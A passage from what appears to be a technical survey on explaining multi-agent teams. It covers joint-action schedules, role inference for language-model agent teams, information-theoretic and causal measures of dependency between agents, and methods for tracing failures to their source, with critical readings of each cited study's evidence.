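*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) summarises what the team does over time rather than the roles of individual agents. It produces a timetable of joint actions, whereas the Hasse diagrams of the previous methods show only the task orderings that are certain. Wai and colleagues trained teams with QMIX, froze the policies and recorded 1,000 runs per task. MEASE then works in three stages.

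The first stage stores the runs in an episodic memory, a network that keeps explicit templates of past events. An event is the joint action at one time step. The memory finds the template closest to each new event. If the match reaches a set threshold, the memory adjusts that template slightly; otherwise, it creates a new one. It matches whole runs to templates in the same way, and stores the order of events by letting the activity of earlier events fade. In a StarCraft task with four tanks, this reduced 37,647 events to 8,012 event templates and 48 run templates.

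The second stage divides a run into time intervals and averages the events in each. The third, called MASA, keeps an action only if at least M agents perform it in that interval (M was 2 in the experiments), and merges consecutive intervals with the same pattern. Wai and colleagues report that this typically shortens an episode by 90% to 95%.

The schedule for the four tanks is easy to follow. They move away from the enemy, spread out to the north and south, move away again, and then advance. From step 13 they concentrate their fire on enemy 1, then on enemies 4, 2 and 3.

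The simplification can remove exactly what an engineer wants to know about roles. Applied to the ordinary run of the crate team, with M = 2, it gives:

| Stage | What the robots do | What the schedule keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A finds, B and C wait | Wait |
| 2 | A calls, B and C approach | Approach |
| 3 | A and B lift, C stands by | Lift |
| 4 | A and B carry, C returns | Carry |

The schedule is "wait, approach, lift, carry", which is the same as B's sequence. It omits the search and the call because only one robot performs them, although nothing else would happen without them. It also omits everything that distinguishes C. MASA records how many agents perform an action but not which ones, so the schedule does not show who performed even the actions it includes. Setting M to 1 would restore A's actions but make the schedule longer.

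### Replay as a test of a schedule

Like a policy graph, and unlike a role label, a schedule can be put to the test by having a team carry it out. Wai and colleagues had the tanks follow MEASE's schedule in place of their networks, in ten sets of 1,000 battles. They then repeated the test with altered schedules:

| What controls the tanks | Win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original QMIX policy | 93.7% | 19.53 |
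| MEASE schedule | 93.2% | 19.59 |
| One direction of the spreading move changed | 88.1% | 19.26 |
| A later move to the west altered | 69.9% | 18.03 |
| Spreading removed | 19.8% | 14.30 |

The abstract states that the explanations achieve 93% of the original policy's performance, but that figure seems to be the schedule's own win rate. The schedule won 93.2% of the time and the original policy 93.7%, so the schedule achieved about 99.5% of the original's performance.

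This is an unusually direct test of whether a summary leaves out anything the team needs, and the altered schedules show that the summary's details matter. But the test covers less than the abstract suggests. The altered moves match the schedule for the task in which four tanks have a single target, and Wai and colleagues report no replays for the other three tasks. They also list this task as having little randomness. When battles unfold in nearly the same way, a fixed list of moves can win without reacting to events.

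The replay therefore shows that the schedule is a good plan for this battle, but not how the learned policy would respond to an unexpected event. The results for the altered schedules have the same limitation. If something pushed a tank off course, the original network might correct the error, whereas a schedule would continue unchanged. For the crate team, a replay of "A finds, A calls, B approaches, A and B lift" would succeed as long as the crate stayed in place and B worked, but would fail whenever C was needed.

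Two of the untested tasks place objects at random positions. In one, three agents balance a ball on a platform and carry it to a target. Replaying a fixed schedule there would have been a much harder test.

Wai and colleagues also asked 31 people to watch ten StarCraft episodes, first without and then with the explanations. The median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. Wai and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped participants predict the team's behaviour. One question was whether the explanation contained accurate information, which participants could judge only against the video.

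### Inferring roles in order to assign them

In August 2026, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ExRole*, connected inferred and imposed roles. They studied teams of three language-model agents that answer questions by searching for documents over several turns. ExRole infers roles from recorded conversations and then trains a team to play them:

1. Describe each recorded turn with 30 numbers, such as how often the agent has searched so far, how often its searches have found evidence and how late in the conversation it is.
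2. Train a network to compress these numbers into a vector from which it can predict the agent's next action, whether the agent will find evidence later and the final reward. Turns with similar prospects then lie close together.
3. Group the vectors with K-means.
4. Give each cluster a name from a fixed list (Researcher, Coordinator, Verifier or Analyst) and a matching instruction, according to its statistics. A cluster with many early searches that find evidence tends to become the Researcher.
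5. Put the instructions into the agents' prompts and train the team by reinforcement learning.

Because the names come from a list, every large enough cluster gets one, whether or not it resembles a real job. For the MuSiQue benchmark, Liu and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at three to match the three agents. They note that four or five clusters separated the data slightly better, and they do not present three as the single best number.

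They measured stability by repeating the clustering three times on the same 323 recorded turns and comparing the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement by chance. The values ranged from 0.61 to 0.85, so the groupings were similar, but a fair number of turns changed cluster. The two tied groupings of the crate robots have an index of −0.5, so they agree less than random groupings would.

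The table shows the percentage of 200 questions that each kind of team answered exactly right. The ExRole version shown is the simpler of two that performed about equally well.

| Team | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16.5 | 36.5 | 27.0 |
| Three agents without roles | 20.0 | 38.0 | 33.5 |
| Hand-written roles | 13.0 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
| Random role prompts | 16.5 | 36.0 | 34.5 |
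| Inferred roles, shuffled | 8.5 | 42.3 | 33.5 |
| ExRole | 31.5 | 49.0 | 30.0 |

ExRole had a large lead on the first two benchmarks. On HotpotQA, where the agents had to search all of Wikipedia, it did worse than a team without roles. Shuffled roles hurt performance on MuSiQue but did better than no roles on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

A separate experiment casts doubt on how much the roles contributed, even on MuSiQue. Liu and colleagues trained four versions under matched conditions, with and without the inferred roles and with and without a method that gives each turn its own credit. The full version scored 30.0, compared with 26.5 without the roles, 29.5 without the credit method, and 29.0 without either. The version with neither was only one point (two questions out of 200) behind the full version, but nine points ahead of the team without roles in the table, so most of the lead in the table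 probably comes from other differences in training. Each version had only one training run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The agents' behaviour depended on their role rather than on which agent held it or when it spoke. Liu and colleagues exchanged roles between agents and varied the speaking order across 3,600 episodes. Agents in the Researcher role searched on 96.6% of their turns, compared with 85.8% for the Analyst and 61.3% for the Verifier. Adding the role to an agent's identity and the stage of the conversation reduced the error in predicting its next action by about 19%.

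By then, however, each agent had its role written in its prompt and had trained with it. The exchange shows that the agents follow their roles, much as a high fit score shows that MOISE+MARL's agents follow theirs. It does not show whether the agents in the original recordings divided the work in the same way. The best evidence on that is still the moderate agreement between repeated clusterings.

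## Inferring which agents depend on which

To call C a reserve is to claim a dependency, because it means that C behaves differently when B does not come. But "depends on" can refer to three relations:

- **Prediction.** Knowing what one agent does helps an observer to guess what another will do.
- **Influence.** If someone made one agent act differently, another would act differently too.
- **Need.** One agent cannot succeed without another.

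Influence and need can occur separately. Holding B back makes C lift, so B influences C, but C does not need B and adds to the reward only when B is away. Two robots that drive to the crate at a fixed time and lift it together need each other, although neither influences the other.

### Predicting one agent from another

*Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning* (Tacchetti, Song et al., 2018) trains a network to predict the next action of every agent in a team, then examines which connections the network used. The network represents the scene as a graph whose nodes are the agents and objects, with an arrow to each agent from every object and every other agent.

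1. For each arrow, the network computes a message, which is a list of numbers, from the states of the sender and the receiver.
2. Each agent's node adds up the incoming messages and combines them with its own state and a memory of earlier steps.
3. The model predicts the agent's next action from the result.
4. After training, the size of a message serves as the strength of that connection at that moment.

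In Stag Hunt, the main example, an agent earns 5 points for an apple it collects alone and 10 for a stag that both agents must step on together. After the model was trained on 500,000 recorded episodes, its messages between the two agents were larger just before they caught a stag than just afterwards. Apples had no such effect, which makes sense because collecting them takes no cooperation. The messages were also larger when apples were scarce and the agents had to compete for them.

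The method needs only recordings, so researchers could apply it to animals or football teams. Message size shows only how much the model uses one agent to predict another, although Tacchetti and colleagues describe it as a measure of influence.

A second version predicted each agent's future reward with and without the arrow from its teammate. Tacchetti and colleagues took a higher prediction with the arrow to mean that the teammate was helping, and they found this around the capture of a stag. But the prediction without the arrow is an average over everything the teammate might be doing, so for a perfect model the differences between the two predictions average to zero. The differences can show when a teammate is more helpful than usual, but not how much an agent needs that teammate.

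Mutual information is a simpler measure of prediction:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The mutual information between X and Y is zero if they are unrelated, and it is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose A signals half the time, and B approaches with probability 0.9 after a signal and 0.2 without one. B then approaches 55% of the time overall, and the mutual information is about 0.275 nats. The total uncertainty about B's choice is 0.688 nats, so knowing whether A signalled removes 40% of it.

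### Changing what one agent does

A message can be informative and still have no effect, for example if the receiving agent's receiver is broken. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, distinguishes positive signalling, where messages reflect what the sender knows or does, from positive listening, where they change what the receiver does. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) warns that measures of signalling do not necessarily indicate listening, and recommends changing the messages to see what effect this has.

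Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a formula. The influence of agent k at one time step is

cₖ = Σ over j ≠ k of KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ Σ over ã of p(aⱼ | ã, sⱼ) p(ã | sⱼ) ]

Here sⱼ is what agent j perceives, and KL again measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first is j's action probabilities given what k did, and the second is the average of j's action probabilities over all the actions ã that k might have taken instead.

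For A and B, the formula compares 0.9 with 0.55 when A signals, which gives 0.293 nats, and 0.2 with 0.55 when A is silent, which gives 0.258. The average is 0.275 nats, the same as the mutual information. Jaques and colleagues prove that the measure, computed this way, equals the mutual information on average.

In Harvest and a similar game about cleaning a river, agents received an extra reward during training for influencing other agents. Teams with this reward earned more than teams without it. In one recording, an agent moved only when going after an apple, and a teammate learned to treat its movement as a sign of an apple out of view.

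The formula weights alternative actions by how often k would choose them, which is a weakness for an engineer analysing a finished team. If A always signalled, the alternatives would have zero weight, and A's calculated influence would be zero even if B would stay put without a signal. Giving every possible action equal weight solves this problem.

The calculation also has to hold everything else fixed, so Jaques and colleagues include B's internal memory as well as its current observation. They could do this because they had built the networks and could store all the inputs.

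### A bell that drives both robots

Now suppose both robots can hear a bell. It rings half the time, and A signals exactly when it rings. B ignores A and approaches with probability 0.9 when the bell rings and 0.2 when it doesn't. The engineer's recordings contain signals and movements but no sound.

| Measurement | A's signal drives B | The bell drives both |
|---|---|---|
| B approaches after a signal, in recordings | 0.90 | 0.90 |
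| B approaches without a signal, in recordings | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mutual information in recordings | 0.275 nats | 0.275 nats |
| B approaches when the engineer switches the signal on | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| B approaches when the engineer switches the signal off | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Influence of A's signal on B | 0.275 nats | 0 |

The recordings are identical, so more of them would not help. The order of events does not show that B depends on A either, because A may react to the bell faster than B does. If the engineer sets the signal by hand, however, the bell still rings half the time, and B approaches with probability 0.55 whichever signal she sets.

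This is confounding, where a hidden common cause makes two things look connected. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the problem is general. If a decision process is known only from observation, one can typically construct a different model that produces the same observations but responds differently to interventions.

A signals every time the bell rings, so recording the bell would not give the engineer any cases where it rings without a signal for comparison. She has to create those cases in a simulator or on the real robots. If she has B's network, she can also keep the bell's sound in its input, remove A's signal, and see whether the action probabilities change.

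A cheaper option is to add some randomness to the agents' actions. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, replace each agent's policy with a mixture:

P(a | s) = (1 − σ) π(a | s) + σ ζ(a)

Here ζ is a random choice made regardless of the situation, and σ is the share of choices that are random. If a fifth of A's choices are random (σ = 0.2), the two explanations imply different probabilities. If B responds to the signal, it still approaches with probability 0.9 after a signal and 0.2 without one. If A and B both respond to the bell, the probabilities become 0.83 and 0.27, because some signals now come without a bell and some bells without a signal.

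Ghosh and colleagues used the method to learn how an environment responds to actions, not to measure influence between agents. Across three coordination tasks with two to four agents, errors in the discovered causal structure fell steadily as σ, the randomness in the agents' actions, grew. They also trained 1,240 models and found that once σ was fixed, the quality of the causal graph made no difference to how well a model coped with new policies, so most of the benefit came from the randomness. Random actions are risky on real robots, which may drop what they are carrying.

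### What a graph of pairs leaves out

Even a graph of true influences can mislead if it is built by comparing only two agents at a time. Suppose C should lift when A has called and B has not come. A calls in half of all runs and, independently, B fails to come in half. A's call and B's absence each have 0.216 nats of mutual information with C's lifting.

A badly trained C might instead lift when A has called *or* B is missing. It would often try to lift a crate that nobody has found, or get in B's way. But both numbers are again 0.216, so the two versions of C have identical graphs.

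A and B together determine C's behaviour completely, so their joint mutual information with C is 0.562 nats. This is 0.131 more than the sum of the two separate amounts, which therefore miss some of the information. But the joint amount is also the same for both versions of C, so to tell them apart, the engineer has to look at what C does in each of the four combinations of conditions. If C lifted when exactly one of the two conditions held, the mutual information of each pair would be zero, and the graph would have no arrows.

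*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for such joint dependencies in teams of language models. Ten agents each guessed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. They could not see each other's guesses, did not know how many agents there were, and were told only whether the sum was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the sum swings back and forth, so they have to respond differently from one another.

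For each pair of agents, Riedl split the information that their current guesses contain about their next ones:

I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; T) = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + R + S

Here T is the pair's next guesses. Uᵢ and Uⱼ are the information about T that only agent i or only agent j provides, R is the information that both provide separately, and S, the synergy, is the information they provide only together. MACIE's synergy index differs because it compares rewards. A further test measured how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and whether they predict it better than the best pair among them.

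Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the last added an instruction to think about what the others might do. Synergy between pairs of agents was above its baseline with all three prompts. Three agents together predicted the next error clearly better than chance only with the last prompt, and even then the third agent added practically nothing to the best pair.

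The evidence for synergy in individual groups is weak. In a test that used the group's error, only about 3.5% of groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance would produce. The combined result was highly significant, so the evidence comes from many small deviations. The three prompts had similar success rates, although groups with both more synergy and more shared information tended to do better.

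Every agent in this game receives the same feedback, so their guesses would be related even if none of them took the others into account. The feedback also depends on the agents' own guesses, so they do influence each other through it. Riedl compared the results with shuffled data and removed trends over time, but makes no claim about causal direction beyond the order of events. Because the prompts were assigned at random, the study does show that prompts change how coordinated a group looks on these measures.

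*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites Riedl's study as a test of whether a team is more than the sum of its parts. This test is better than inferring emergence from a high score, but it is still a test of prediction.

### Effects that run through other agents

Neither prediction nor influence shows whether a dependency matters for the result. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured how much agents in Overcooked relied on each other's actions to reach the shared goal. They used STRIPS, a planning notation that lists what each action requires and what it changes. If one agent puts an onion on the counter and the other can cook only because the onion is there, the second action relies on the first. Agents trained with leading methods earned high rewards with human partners but had consistently low interdependence,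 so high rewards do not prove that partners relied on each other.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of a single action's effect on the outcome passed through particular agents. Its main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician can override it. If a different recommendation would have saved the patient, that might be because the treatment was better or because the clinician would have reacted to it differently.

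Calculating the effect that passes through the clinician involves three versions of the same run:

1. In the changed version, the AI makes the other recommendation, and everybody reacts naturally.
2. In the actual version, everything happens as recorded.
3. In the mixed version, the AI makes its original recommendation and repeats all its later actions, but the clinician acts as in the changed version.

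The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the mixed version and the actual one.

In one run of the crate example, A signalled, B came and the team earned 12. If A had been silent, nobody would have come, so the total effect of silence is −12. To calculate the B-specific effect, B stays away as if A had been silent, while C repeats its recorded actions and stands by. The team earns nothing, so this effect is also −12. Blocking only the signal to B reduces the team's earnings by only 6, because C steps in. The B-specific effect measures how much of the total effect went through B in this run, without letting other agents compensate.

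In the sepsis simulation, Triantafyllou and colleagues collected failed treatments and 9,197 alternative actions that would probably have prevented the failure. The more the clinician trusted the AI, the less of an alternative action's effect passed through the clinician. But even when trust was fairly high (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, so blaming the AI alone for these failures would be misleading.

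### Splitting the whole effect

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, extended the method to split the total effect of an action into two parts:

total effect = effect through agents − reverse effect through the environment

The effect through agents is the change in outcome if all agents react to the new action but the environment does not. The reverse effect is the change in outcome from the fully changed run, where both react, back to the run where only the agents do. Subtracting the reverse effect from the effect through agents adds the environment's part.

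In one failed treatment, overriding the AI at step 10 would have raised the chance of success by 0.82. Of this, 0.374 (46%) came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 (54%) from the change in the patient's condition. Shapley values then divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. This step is necessary because the two agents' separate effects do not sum to their joint effect. In tests on 8,728 alternative actions, the difference was as large as 95%.

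When an action works only through both routes together, the split between them depends on which is calculated first. Suppose an action by A opens a gate and also makes B come, and the team needs both to earn 12 points. If B comes but the gate stays shut, the team earns nothing, so the effect through agents is 0 and all 12 points are attributed to the environment. If the calculation started with the environment, all 12 would be attributed to the agents. The two parts always add up to the total effect, but the formula assigns their interaction to the environment by convention.

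Agents that only pass on information can also be missing from the result. In a grid world, a language model called the Planner told two robots what to fetch and where to take it. Triantafyllou and colleagues made one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the Planner sent it to a different destination in response. But the method gave the Planner a score of zero and assigned the entire effect through agents to the robot, because the Planner cannot change the environment directly. This scoring is reasonable for recording who carried out the change, but it would be a poor guide to who depends on whom. A robot that only relayed A's signal to B would also score zero.

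These methods concern what would have happened in one particular run with the same random influences. Interventions alone cannot show this, because nobody can treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that even experimental data do not determine the answer without further assumptions. They assume noise monotonicity, which means that each random influence pushes a variable in a consistent direction along some fixed ordering of its values. In a test where they knew the true causal model, assuming a wrong ordering could cause large errors.

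### Tracing a failure to its source

When a team of agents breaks down, an engineer wants to know which agent failed first and how the failure spread. The first agent to look unstable may not be the source, because a small error by agent A might hardly affect A's own decisions but severely disrupt agent B's.

Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, address this in two stages. The first stage looks for agents whose decisions have become fragile:

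1. Take the action that the agent's policy currently prefers and compute J, the negative logarithm of its probability.
2. Change the agent's observation o by a small amount η, and compute J again.
3. Compare the result with a straight-line forecast from the gradient: L = J(o + η) − J(o) − ∇J(o)·η.
4. Flag the agent when L goes well outside its range in fault-free runs.

A large L means the policy is in a region where a small change in what the agent perceives can have a disproportionately large effect. The first agent flagged is the provisional source.

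The second stage checks whether the trouble came from another agent. It uses a critic, a network that estimates future reward from the state and the actions of all agents. For a flagged agent i and a teammate j, the method computes the gradient g and the second derivatives H of i's negative critic value with respect to j's action, then calculates D = gᵀHg. If D is positive, small deviations by j have a growing effect. The method adds up j's abnormal instability over the recent steps where D was positive, giving later steps more weight. It then moves to the teammate with the highest total and repeats this until no substantial source remains or it would revisit an agent.

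In one run with five agents, Shefin and colleagues disturbed agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. Their method flagged agent 1 first, at step 7, and its second stage correctly traced the failure to agent 3. The method also draws a "contagion graph", with arrows that show the strength and timing of each connection.

The tests used cooperative navigation and a three-against-three StarCraft battle. In each run, an attack forced one agent to take bad actions, so the true source was known. The teams had learned with MADDPG or HATRPO, which limits how much a policy can change in one update.

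| Task and training method | Correct after first stage | Wrong first flags corrected | Correct after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 agents, MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Navigation, 3 agents, HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Navigation, 5 agents, MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Navigation, 5 agents, HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
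| StarCraft, HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

These scores are high, but most of the accuracy comes from the first stage. The StarCraft result with MADDPG is also puzzling. If the second stage had corrected 70.8% of the errors without introducing new ones, the final accuracy would be about 95%, not 88.2%. Perhaps some errors were of another kind, or the second stage changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

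Shefin and colleagues report no baseline because, they say, earlier methods address different problems. A simple baseline would have been useful. The attack makes an agent take actions that its own policy would not choose, so anyone who has the policies could look for the first such action. This would not work if the fault lay in a sensor, and a more elaborate method might be useful in that case.

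They also tested the arrows by intervening. In the same episode, they attacked an agent once when the critic indicated strong, growing influence on a teammate and once when it did not. In navigation, the teammate stayed unstable for longer after the first kind of attack in 71% to 82% of comparisons. In StarCraft, the figure was only 55% to 60%, where 50% would be chance. Across all the tests, the first kind of attack reduced reward more in 48% to 62% of comparisons. The arrows therefore predict instability in navigation quite well, but they poorly predict how much damage a failure will do.

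When all agents share one reward, the arrows may not show which teammate an agent affects. Each agent's critic then estimates the same quantity, the team's future reward, so the effect of agent j's action should be almost the same in every critic. The gradient can still show that j matters to the team. The method also assumes that each failure has a single source.

### Changing graphs, larger teams and known answers

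One agent may depend strongly on another at one moment and not at all for the rest of a run. If B fails to arrive in one run out of ten and C reacts perfectly, B's arrival carries 0.325 nats of information about C's choice at the moment of lifting. Averaged over a run of 100 steps in which nothing else connects them, this falls to 0.003 nats. Jaques and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained agents, whose influence through messages was above average in less than 10% of time steps. Relational forward models and contagion graphs avoid averaging over the whole run by giving separate dependency strengths for each moment or short period.

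But shorter periods contain less data, and mutual information estimated from few observations tends to be too high. For two yes-or-no variables, the excess is roughly 1/(2N) nats with N independent observations. With ten observations, the estimate for two unrelated robots would be about 0.05 nats. Riedl therefore sorted the guesses into only two categories and corrected for the bias.

Larger teams make this worse, because there are more connections to estimate and more chances of a false one. Three agents have 6 possible arrows, five have 20, and twenty have 380, as well as 1,140 groups of three. In navigation, Shefin and colleagues needed 6,000 test runs to check every arrow for three agents and 20,000 for five. In practice, an engineer has to limit the search, for example to robots that can perceive or physically affect each other. This is safe only if she has not overlooked a channel such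 as the bell.

The true dependencies between agents are rarely known, but researchers can build known dependencies into a test. Grupen designed a small game in which two agents had to pull the correct levers in the right order before one of them could choose a door, then recovered the connections by editing the agents' concepts. Triantafyllou and colleagues programmed a team of six agents with a known causal model. Their estimates remained fairly accurate when the rate of random actions they assumed for each agent was off by up to 0.05.

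Such tests should also include connections that look real but are not. For the crate team, an engineer could train one version in which B responds to A's signal and another in which both respond to a bell. She could also add a third agent, C, that lifts only when A has signaled and B is missing. A method that finds an arrow from A to B in both versions is measuring how well A's behavior predicts B's, not whether B depends on A. A method that finds the arrow only in the first version, and also identifies when C lifts, would give her most of what she needs to know about this team.
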